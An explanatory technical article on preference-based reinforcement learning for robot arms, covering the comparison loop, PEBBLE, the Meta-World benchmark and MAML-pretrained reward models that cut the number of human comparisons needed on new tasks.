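# Few-shot adaptation of meta-learned reward models to new robot tasks

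## Learning a robot's reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a robot a task without anyone writing a formula for success. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A program uses many such answers to learn a numerical score for the robot's behaviour, and the robot practises until it scores well. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a tidy table or a natural walk. Its main drawback is the number of answers it needs. A robot arm learning from scratch can need thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, to learn one household job such as opening a drawer. Few-shot adaptation aims to reduce this to a few dozen by reusing what a program has learned from other tasks.

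### Reward, policy and task

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Researchers write a task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the state that follows each action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a robot arm, the state might hold the positions of the gripper and a drawer, and an action might be a small movement of the gripper. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. Opening a drawer and closing it can involve the same arm, drawer and physics, and differ only in the reward.

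Writing that reward by hand is difficult. A reward given only for completing the task gives an untrained robot almost nothing to learn from, while a more detailed one can encourage shortcuts. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. They then trained it to walk on both legs using 200 answers from a person.

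### The comparison loop

The loop that most later work uses comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who scaled an older idea up to deep neural networks. It replaces the hand-written reward with a reward model, a learned function $\hat r(s,a)$ that gives each state and action a number for how good it is. The loop has four steps:

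1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program cuts short segments of behaviour from the store and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or skips the question.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm retrains the policy to earn a high return under the new reward model, and the loop starts again.

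In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because the policy keeps finding behaviour that earlier comparisons didn't cover. If the reward model overrates some of that behaviour, the next round of comparisons can expose the error.

Fitting a reward to answers of the form "this one is better" requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat G(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for the predicted return of a segment $\sigma$. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as

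$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat G(\sigma^2)}}.$$

If the predicted returns are 3 and 2, the probability of preferring the first is $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

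Training adjusts the weights of the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)} \big( y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person chose $\sigma^2$ and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, choosing the first segment costs $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and choosing the second costs about 1.31. The correction follows the surprise. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap in returns has size 0.27 after the expected answer and 0.73 after the unexpected one, so an unexpected answer pushes the two predicted returns harder. Since people also slip when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that an answer is random.

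For the last step of the loop, much of the later robot work uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed for continuous movements. It maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big( r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much weight that variety gets. One network, the critic, estimates the long-run value $Q(s,a)$ of taking an action in a state. Training moves this estimate toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Another network, the actor, is the policy. Training shifts it toward actions with high critic values, while the entropy bonus keeps it trying alternatives. SAC is also off-policy, meaning it can learn from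 experience gathered under earlier versions of the policy. Reusing this experience greatly reduces how much new experience it needs, which matters because even simple tasks can take millions of steps.

### Why a few answers leave the reward open

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit of information, but a reward model has to score every state and action the robot might encounter. For example, suppose a robot is learning to close a sliding window, each segment lasts 25 time steps, and there are two candidate rewards. The movement reward gives 0.2 for each centimetre the window moves toward closed, and the contact reward gives 0.1 for each time step in which the gripper touches the handle.

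| Segment | Steps touching the handle | Window movement | Return, movement reward | Return, contact reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 cm | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 cm | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 cm | 0 | 0 |
| D | 25 | 0 cm | 0 | 2.5 |
| E | 0 | 10 cm | 2 | 0 |

A person who compares A, B and C will prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Both rewards give these segments the same returns, and hence the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same loss, so repeating the three comparisons would not distinguish the rewards. The robot could then produce D, in which it holds the handle and does nothing, and E, in which it pushes the window by the frame. The predicted probability that the person prefers E to D is 0.88 under the movement reward and 0.08 under the contact reward. A policy trained on the contact reward would grip the handle and stay there, because idle gripping earns 2.5 per segment and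 closing the window earns only 2.

One comparison of D with E would settle this case, but the robot first has to produce both segments, and the program has to select that pair. A real reward model also leaves open far more than two candidates. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) notes that many reward functions agree with the same set of answers, and that the choice among them becomes arbitrary when answers are scarce. The same ambiguity exists within a single segment, because the loss constrains only the sum of the rewards over its steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) notes that many ways of dividing that sum over the steps explain an answer equally well, although the policy then trains on the rewards for individual steps.

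Some of the ambiguity is permanent but harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited comparisons may not identify a single reward function. For example, error-free answers cannot distinguish a reward function from one with every reward doubled, but both have the same best policy. They consider ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use, which is not true of the two window rewards.

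Until the answers distinguish between such candidates, a network that starts from random weights will learn one or another depending partly on chance and partly on its architecture. A prior, meaning whatever favours some reward functions over others before any answer on the new task, can make the result less haphazard. If earlier tasks nearly always rewarded moving an object, a reward model shaped by them should favour the movement reward. It would do so even if this person wanted the robot to hold the handle still.

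### PEBBLE, the baseline of 2021

Many few-shot methods measure their savings against PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021), which learns each task separately and adds initial exploration and relabelling to the loop. Before anyone answers questions, the robot explores and earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored state. This produces more varied clips than random twitching, which would give a person little to compare. The paper calls this phase unsupervised pre-training, but it involves no earlier tasks. Relabelling is needed because SAC reuses old experience, and the rewards stored with it go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all of them after each refit. It also tries to choose useful questions, such as pairs whose predicted probability is close to one half.

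The number of comparisons varied widely with the task. On simulated walking and running, Lee and colleagues tested 400 to 1,400 comparisons, and 1,400 were enough to match SAC trained on the true reward. On robot-arm tasks, they tested 2,500 to 10,000 for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 and 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At three to five seconds per answer, 25,000 comparisons would take one person about 21 to 35 hours. No person gave the answers in these experiments. When the researchers did act as teachers, they used 50 queries to teach a one-legged hopper a backflip and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a leg, so the method does not always need thousands of answers. Arm tasks seem to need especially many. One reason, according to Hejna and Sadigh (2022) in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop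 RL*, is that the tasks come in stages, and a person cannot give useful answers about where a block should go until the robot has learned to grasp it.

The large budgets were possible because the answers came from an artificial labeller, a program that adds up the benchmark's hidden reward over each segment and prefers the larger total. It answers instantly, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the final policy does. It is also more consistent than any person, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced labellers with particular faults. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of the clip. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither segment is good. PEBBLE did fairly well when the labels were correct, even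 with ties and skips, but often did poorly with the two labellers that could prefer the worse segment. A budget measured with a perfect labeller probably underestimates how many comparisons people would have to answer, and it becomes less reliable as the budget shrinks and each error matters more.

### Meta-World and its splits

Most of the robot-arm results use Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 tabletop tasks that Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built to study transfer between tasks. The same arm, a Sawyer, performs every task. Each observation is a list of 39 numbers: the gripper's position and opening, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous time step, and the goal position. Entries that a task does not need are zero. An action is four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for its fingers. Success usually means bringing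 the object within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

The benchmark separates two kinds of novelty. A new variation keeps the kind of task but changes positions, such as that of the puck the arm has to reach. A new family is a different kind of task, such as opening a window instead of reaching for a puck. The ML1 split tests new variations within one family, with 50 sets of positions for training and 50 others for testing. The ML10 and ML45 splits test new families, with 10 and 45 families respectively for training and 5 others for testing.

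How far a method has to generalise depends heavily on the split. Yu and colleagues tested three methods that adapt a policy without a reward model, and the better two succeeded on roughly 32% to 40% of attempts at the held-out families. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, again found modest results on ML10 and ML45 and less difficulty on ML1. A claim that a method "adapts to new tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the tasks were new variations or new families.

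Results on the benchmark are also hard to compare because it has had two sets of reward functions, and many papers did not report which they used. In the pick-and-place task, the older reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the newer one reaches at most 10. McLean and colleagues consider results from the two sets not comparable. The choice matters for preference learning beyond the difference in scale, because the artificial labeller bases its answers on this reward and the two versions may rank some pairs differently.

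Setups also differ in whether the robot can see the goal position. McLean and colleagues describe it as hidden in tests of adaptation, and Hejna and Sadigh hide it too. *METTA* (2026), a paper on adapting policies, hides it in ML1 but shows it in ML10 and ML45, and presents this as standard. When the goal is hidden, the comparisons have to convey where the drawer should end up as well as what to do with it, which is harder with only a few dozen answers.

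### The few-shot problem

Hejna and Sadigh state the problem formally. Tasks are drawn from a distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$. Each task $\tau_i = (P_i, r_i)$ has its own unknown reward function $r_i$ and sometimes its own transition probabilities $P_i$, while all tasks share the states $S$, the actions $A$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. The learner receives data from $N$ pretraining tasks, then has to learn a good policy for a new target task $\tau_{\text{new}}$ from the same distribution, using as few comparisons as possible. This formulation does not specify how the pretraining data should help. The data might provide starting weights, as in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a short description of the task, or a complete first guess at the reward.

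Assuming that all tasks come from one distribution rules out a target task unlike any in the earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh expect training a reward model from scratch to work better than adapting an old one for a task far outside that distribution. The assumption is hard to check because ten task families are a very small sample, and because Yu and colleagues deliberately chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure. No one will make that selection for a household robot.

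Because the tasks share the same states and actions, the robot's body and sensors cannot change between tasks. A reward model that takes Meta-World's 39 numbers as input cannot be applied directly to an arm that uses camera images, a robot with two grippers, or a scene with three relevant objects.

Each task also has one fixed reward that depends only on the current state and action. This rules out a person who changes their mind partway through a task, two people who want different things from the same drawer, and preferences about past behavior, such as never searching the same shelf twice, unless the state records where the robot has been. The physics can differ between tasks, so one task may involve a door that swings and another a drawer that slides.

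The earlier data can take almost any form, as long as they contain the information needed to estimate the earlier rewards. Recordings of a robot's movements with no scores, comparisons or known purpose are not enough.

Finally, "few-shot" means a small number of comparisons on the target task and "zero-shot" means none, however much labelling went into the pretraining tasks. Hejna and Sadigh used 6,000 artificial comparisons for every variation of every earlier Meta-World family. Such labels take little effort if a program can produce them, but if people had to give them, the reward model would reduce total labelling only after it had been used for a great many new tasks.

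## Meta-learning a starting point for the reward model

When a neural network is trained on only a few dozen comparisons, the result depends heavily on its starting weights. Hejna and Sadigh therefore use earlier tasks to find starting weights from which a little training on a new task's comparisons produces a good reward model. On most of their arm tasks, this cut the number of comparisons to a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets.

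The search uses MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). MAML is designed for any model that learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. It treats a whole task as one training example and trains the model to have low error on each task after adapting to it.

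### How pretraining finds the weights

Pretraining needs a separate set of comparisons for each earlier task. For Meta-World, Hejna and Sadigh used 10 task families with 25 variations each, which gave 250 reward functions. At 6,000 comparisons per function, they used 1.5 million in all. For each variation, they ran 15 episodes of a scripted policy that could do the task, 25 episodes of policies for other variations of the same family, 10 of policies for other families, and 2 of random actions. They added some noise to the scripted actions, then drew pairs of 25-step segments at random. Clips of a policy that pulls a drawer to the wrong position help the reward model learn where the drawer should stop, and clips of policies for other families help it learn which object matters.

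Training then alternates between an inner and an outer step. The inner step rehearses what will happen on a new task. It takes the shared weights $\psi$ and moves them once to fit the comparisons $\mathcal{D}_i$ of earlier task $i$:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on comparisons, averaged over the set. The gradient $\nabla_\psi$ lists the slope of that loss with respect to each weight, and the inner learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The outer step measures the loss of the adapted weights and changes the shared weights to reduce it:

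$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big).$$

$N$ is the number of pretraining tasks, $\beta$ is the outer learning rate, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old $\psi$. The program discards the adapted weights $\psi_i'$ after each round and keeps only $\psi$.

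Each round used four tasks, with 32 comparisons per task for the inner step and another 32 for the outer step. Both samples appear as $\mathcal{D}_i$ in the formula, but they need to be separate. If both steps used the same 32 comparisons, a starting point that let the network memorise 32 answers would look as good as one that let it learn the task. The outer learning rate was 0.0001. The inner rate was nominally 0.001, but it was learned along with the weights during pretraining.

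The outer gradient is harder to compute than an ordinary one, because changing $\psi$ also changes the inner step. By the chain rule, task $i$ contributes

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\psi_i', \mathcal{D}_i),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2_\psi$ gives the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient. It takes an extra pass through the network, so they also tried an approximation that leaves the second derivatives out.

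### A worked example

The window example from the previous section shows what this procedure changes. Suppose the reward model is linear, with one weight for the window's movement and one for the gripper's contact with the handle, and there are two pretraining tasks. In the closing task, only movement counts, so the best weights are $(1, 0)$. In the holding task, the robot has to keep hold of the handle, so the best weights are $(0, 1)$.

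Suppose also that, in both features, clips differ from one another twice as much in the closing task as in the holding task. Larger differences make the loss change faster as the weights move, so the program learns the closing task in fewer steps. For a linear reward, doubling the differences roughly quadruples the curvature $\rho$ of the loss, so let $\rho$ be 0.8 for closing and 0.2 for holding.

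Replacing the cross-entropy with the quadratic loss $\mathcal{L}_i(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho_i \lVert w - w_i^* \rVert^2$, where $w_i^*$ are the task's best weights, makes the arithmetic exact. The two losses have a similar shape when the clips in a pair have similar predicted returns. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) solved this linear case with a squared loss in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* With $\alpha = 1$, one inner step covers a fraction $\rho_i$ of the distance to the best weights, which is 80% for closing and 20% for holding.

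Minimising the average loss gives each task an influence proportional to $\rho_i$, so the resulting weights are $0.8\,(1,0) + 0.2\,(0,1) = (0.8, 0.2)$, close to those for the closing task. MAML instead gives each task an influence proportional to $\rho_i(1-\alpha\rho_i)^2$. One factor of $(1-\alpha\rho_i)$ is the share of the distance that remains after the inner step, and the other comes from the chain rule. The influences are $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$ for closing and $0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.128$ for holding, a ratio of one to four, so MAML starts at $(0.2, 0.8)$.

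| | Average-loss start | Meta-learned start |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (movement, contact) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Mean loss before adapting | 0.080 | 0.260 |
| Weights after one step on closing | (0.96, 0.04) | (0.84, 0.16) |
| Weights after one step on holding | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.16, 0.84) |
| Mean loss after one step | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The meta-learned start has more than three times the loss of the average-loss start before adaptation, but less than a third of its loss after each takes one step. One step on the holding task from the average-loss start still leaves a reward that favours moving the window, while one step from the meta-learned start is enough to make the reward favour the right feature in both tasks. MAML can begin far from the closing task because a single step covers most of that distance.

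If both tasks had the same curvature, both methods would start at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the extra computation would not help. More generally, Collins and colleagues find that MAML has a large advantage only when some tasks are much slower to learn than others, and when the best weights for the slow tasks are close together and far from those for the quick ones. The slow tasks must also appear often enough in pretraining. In an image-classification test, MAML's lead on new hard tasks was about 12 percentage points when hard tasks made up 99% of training and under 4 points when they made up 1%.

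A small sample in the inner step also weakens the effect. The figures above assume an exact gradient, but a step based on few examples is noisy, and the noise does the most damage in the task where steps are large. Under the formula of Collins and colleagues, the meta-learned start in this example would move to about $(0.38, 0.62)$ with 32 examples per inner step and to $(0.63, 0.37)$ with 8, back on the side of the closing task. Their formula is for numerical labels, so it is only a rough guide to comparisons, but it suggests that MAML has less advantage over ordinary pretraining when each step uses very few answers.

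### Adapting while the robot learns

The robot begins the new task with a pretrained reward model and an untrained policy. In the simulated arm experiments, the program stopped every 5,000 time steps for a session of 8 to 20 comparisons. It chose the first session's pairs at random. For later sessions, three pretrained reward networks each predicted the probability that the person would prefer the first segment in a pair, and the program chose the pairs for which the standard deviation of the three predictions was largest.

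For example, if the three networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair of clips, the pair is worth asking about because either answer will contradict at least one network. If all three predict 0.5, the pair is not worth asking about, because the two clips may simply be equally good. Hejna and Sadigh found that this selection helped noticeably in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. Because all three networks learned from the same earlier tasks, they may also have learned the same mistake. In that case they will agree on the pairs that would expose it, so the program is unlikely to ask about those pairs.

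After each session the program refits the reward model as follows:

1. It returns every network to its pretrained weights $\psi$.
2. It takes gradient steps on all the answers collected so far for the new task, not only the latest ones. It stops when the model predicts 95% of them correctly, or after 40 steps.
3. If accuracy is still below 95%, it continues with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.
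4. SAC goes on training the policy, with rewards recomputed from the refitted model.

Adaptation restarts from $\psi$ and discards the previous fit because pretraining selected $\psi$ so that good reward models lie a few steps away from it. Pretraining doesn't ensure this for the parameters fitted in the last session.

Resetting the weights to $\psi$ before each refit matters because the data keep shifting. Early clips of the window task show an arm waving, and later ones show windows half closed. The weights that best fit eight answers about waving may be a poor starting point for learning about half-closed windows. Collecting 200 comparisons in sessions of 8 takes 25 sessions. Without a reset, the program would use the answers about the clumsiest behaviour in 25 successive refits, each starting where the last one ended, and the weights could travel up to 1,000 steps from $\psi$. With a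 reset, the last refit fits all 200 answers together and takes at most 40 steps from $\psi$, unless the program has to switch to Adam.

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018) builds on the statistical result that taking a few gradient steps from a starting point amounts to combining the new data with a Gaussian prior centred on that point. This is exact for a quadratic loss and, as Xu, Ratner and colleagues say, a coarse approximation for deep networks. The prior is stronger when fewer steps are taken. In the worked example, 80% of the initial distance to the holding task's weights remains after one step and 11% after ten. Resetting to the starting point before each fit keeps the prior centred on what was learned from the earlier tasks. Without a reset, each fit becomes the centre of the next prior, so the program counts the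 old answers again.

Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with a version that started from the same pretrained weights but never returned to them. On the arm tasks, this version generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. It did almost as well as the full method at making a simulated cheetah run at a set speed. The version without resets also differed in using Adam throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the reset.

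### Where the earlier comparisons come from

Since people could hardly give 1.5 million answers, Hejna and Sadigh describe three ways for a program to produce them.

| Source | How the program answers a comparison | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Known rewards | Compares total rewards, as the artificial labeller does | Someone has already written an adequate reward for every earlier task |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Infers a reward from skilled behaviour, then compares totals | The behaviour is close to optimal, and the program has a sound model of how such behaviour relates to the reward |
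| One task's policy preferred to another's | For task $i$, prefers a segment from the policy for task $i$ to a segment from any other policy | A working policy exists for every earlier task, and its behaviour looks different from that of the others |

Relying on known rewards is somewhat awkward, because people turn to comparisons when rewards are hard to write. It is reasonable in a simulator, where the benchmark's designers have already written the rewards. Hejna and Sadigh's experiments relied only on known rewards, and later work still depends on them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which attaches a reason to each comparison, used the benchmark's own rewards to label 2,000 pairs for each of three Meta-World training tasks, and then tested on a held-out pick-and-place task.

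Inverse reinforcement learning removes the need to write rewards but brings back the ambiguity described in the previous section, since many reward functions can explain the same skilled behaviour. Preferring one policy to another is the least demanding of the three methods and probably the crudest. For example, opening and closing a drawer may both begin with a reach for the handle. Comparing two such reaches gives almost no information about the task, yet the program would still label one as better. It would also never compare a good attempt with a mediocre one at the same task, and those are the comparisons from which a reward model learns to recognise partial progress.

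### Pretraining, policy adaptation and Meta-Reward-Net

MAML and ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning use the same earlier data and the same kind of gradient steps on the new task, but they have different objectives. Ordinary pretraining lowers the average loss before adaptation, as in the left-hand column of the worked example, while MAML lowers the loss after adaptation.

Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters for learned rewards. They applied MAML to inverse reinforcement learning in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to a target or carry an object from one place to another, and gave each method five demonstrations of every new task. These are the success rates for new combinations of objects and places in familiar houses:

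| Starting weights for the reward model | Carrying an object | Walking to a target |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| Average-loss pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% |
| Meta-learned | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Meta-learned, before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% |

Average-loss pretraining did worse than no pretraining. The meta-learned weights did best, although they were nearly useless as a reward model on their own, much as in the worked example. The paper gives an overall success rate of 77.3% for the meta-learned version, but the two rates in the table average about 72%, so one of its figures is probably wrong. The methods rank in the same order either way. These results come from demonstrations in a navigation task, and they don't establish that ordinary pretraining would fail with comparisons on a robot arm. Hejna and Sadigh did not test ordinary pretraining by itself, since their version without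 resets also started from meta-learned weights.

Meta-reinforcement learning applies the same idea to the policy. In Finn and colleagues' version, the robot makes a few attempts at the new task, receives a reward for each, and takes a gradient step toward the actions that received higher rewards. Each further step needs fresh attempts, because the gradient is valid only for the current policy. This approach needs a reward for the new task, which is unavailable when a person can offer only comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh also expect, but did not test, that adapting a policy directly from human feedback would take more answers than adapting a reward, since reinforcement learning is a harder problem than fitting a model to labelled pairs. When the reward is adapted instead, the person answers fewer questions, but the robot needs more practice because SAC still has to learn the policy from the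 beginning.

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) does both levels of learning within a single task and uses no earlier tasks. It learns rewards that train a good critic on that task, rather than weights that adapt well to many tasks, as MAML does. The program copies the critic, trains the copy for one step on the current learned rewards, and checks how well the copy predicts the person's answers. It makes each prediction by putting the copy's value for the first state and action of each segment into the Bradley-Terry formula, in place of the segment's return. This is a loose substitute, since the value also counts rewards that come after the segment ends. The program then traces the prediction error back through the copy's update and adjusts the reward model so that the next critic will predict better. It also keeps the usual loss on comparisons.

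Meta-Reward-Net did better than PEBBLE with 100 comparisons for opening a window and 1,000 for opening a door, and its lead shrank as the number of comparisons grew. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate critic, but their direct evidence is thin. On door opening, the critic's mean squared error was 0.48 against PEBBLE's 0.52, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05 over ten runs. Since the method works within one task, it could in principle start from meta-learned weights.

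### Origins in goal images and demonstrations

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used MAML to train a classifier that recognizes when a robot has completed a task, before anyone applied MAML to comparisons. A person supplies five images of the finished task, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate. The classifier adapts to those images and then estimates the probability that a new camera image also shows success. The robot uses that probability as its reward.

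During pretraining, the inner step of this method uses only images of success, while the outer step tests the adapted classifier on both successes and failures. Pretraining therefore favours starting weights that let the classifier learn what to reject from a few positive examples, so the person never has to think up examples of failure. Xie and colleagues set the reward to zero whenever the classifier's predicted probability of success fell below a threshold, to limit the damage from images it wrongly accepted. They used the method to arrange objects with a real Sawyer arm.

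Images of success suit tasks with a visible end state. Hejna and Sadigh point out that such images are less suited to goals like running at a certain speed or driving comfortably, which depend on what happens along the way. A success classifier also tends to give the robot little guidance until it has nearly finished the task. Comparisons can express a preference about how the robot moves, and they can rank two attempts that both fail.

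Xu and colleagues released their meta-inverse reinforcement learning method a few months before the work on goal images. It learns from whole demonstrations and needs a lot of computation. To update the reward, the program has to find the best policy under the current reward and compare its behaviour with the demonstration. MAML then has to differentiate through that calculation. Xu and colleagues managed this in navigation problems where the effect of every action was known. It would be very difficult on a robot arm, where finding a good policy can take millions of steps. The loss on comparisons needs only the reward model's totals for two recorded clips, so both the inner and the outer step take little computation.

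*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) uses demonstrations without task labels to infer a hidden variable that identifies the task, rather than learning starting weights. This makes it closer to the task embeddings of later preference-learning work.

Researchers have since applied Hejna and Sadigh's scheme to reward models for language models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) treats each user as a task with only a few comparisons. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task. With 100 comparisons in the target language, its method improved win rates over standard training by up to 33.4%.

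## How many comparisons the meta-learned model needs

Starting from meta-learned reward weights, a simulated robot arm learned to close a window from 200 artificially answered comparisons and to sweep an object into a hole from 2,500. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on 10 Meta-World task families and tested it on six other tasks, with five random seeds for each method. On almost all of these six tasks, the policy reached a success rate near 100%. PEBBLE could not learn a meaningful policy from the same number of comparisons.

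### Six arm tasks

| Test task | Answers, meta-learned model | Answers, PEBBLE's larger budget | Closest pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 200 | 4,000 | Opening a window |
| Closing a door | 200 | 4,000 | Opening a door |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | 10,000 | Opening a door |
| Pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 | Pressing a button from above |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | Closing a drawer |
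| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 | Sweeping |

The meta-learned model did at least as well as PEBBLE with a twentieth of the comparisons in PEBBLE's larger budget. It also matched the final performance of SAC trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button. The test was fair to PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh improved its results by changing its segment length and asking for comparisons more often, and they left out its initial exploration because it made little difference on arm tasks.

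The factor of 20 compares two budgets the researchers chose, so it is only a rough measure of the saving. PEBBLE failed to learn window closing from 200 answers and had 4,000 in the other test, but it might have learned the task from 1,000. The meta-learned model may also have had more answers than it needed. It did nearly as well with half the budget, which was 100 answers for closing the window, 250 for unlocking the door and 1,250 for sweeping.

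Most of these numbers are still well above a few dozen. At three to five seconds each, 200 answers take 10 to 17 minutes, while 2,500 take two to three and a half hours. Sweeping needs 125 sessions of 20 questions, spread over 625,000 time steps. This is probably partly because the arm still has to learn the task in stages, even with a better starting point for the reward. Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that the hardest tasks still take more answers than they would like.

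### How new the test tasks were

The last column of the table relies on a list of pretraining tasks in Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. This was a course project that generated its data with the original code. The list also includes reaching, pushing, picking up and placing an object, inserting a peg, and basketball. Hejna and Sadigh say they slightly modified ML10 to include some of PEBBLE's hardest tasks, so their list may differ a little.

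If the lists match, five of the six test tasks have an obvious counterpart in pretraining. The rewards for opening and closing a window, for example, both favor moving the gripper toward the handle and the handle toward a target, and differ only in which end of the track the target is on. Meta-World counts these as different families, but a reward model that has learned to track the window needs only a modest correction. Unlocking a door is the least familiar of the six tasks, and the model still solved it. The results are good evidence of transfer between closely related tasks, but much weaker evidence of transfer to a task with an unfamiliar object.

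Kapnadak and colleagues also tried a less familiar task, pulling a lever. They could not get the original MAML code to run, so they rewrote it. Their reward model learned to predict artificial answers well for both the lever and the drawer. Reptile, a simpler form of meta-learning that moves the starting weights toward each task's adapted weights, did about as well as MAML. However, they trained no policies, so they didn't test whether the reward model could teach a robot either task.

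The near-perfect success rates contrast with MAML's modest results when it adapts policies to ML10's held-out families. McLean and colleagues link those results to the small number of training families. The tasks here closely resemble one another, and the reward model also has an easier job. It only has to score behaviour well enough for SAC to improve over hundreds of thousands of steps on the new task, whereas a policy that adapts after a few attempts does not get that practice.

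### Running at a set speed

The smallest budget with an artificial labeller was about 100 comparisons, on a task with very little to learn. In this task, Cheetah Velocity, a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run at an unknown target speed. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained the reward model on ten speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second and tested it on a held-out speed of 1.5. It needed about 100 comparisons whether they arrived in sessions of 3, 5 or 10. PEBBLE performed far worse even with 1,000.

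This comparison is less fair to PEBBLE than the one on arm tasks. The researchers again left out PEBBLE's initial exploration, although Lee and colleagues had found that it helps with locomotion. The new speed also lay between two that the model had seen, 1.25 and 1.75, so the model had to interpolate between variations of one task.

A hundred answers is still far more than the task requires in principle. If the program knew that the reward depended only on the distance from a target speed, comparing a slower run with a faster one would show whether the target was above or below the midpoint between their speeds. Six correct answers to well-chosen questions could then narrow a range of 2.5 metres per second to about 0.04 metres per second. The meta-learned model, however, has no single setting for the target speed, so more than 100,000 weights in each network have to change. The cheetah also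 has to learn to run before it can produce useful clips.

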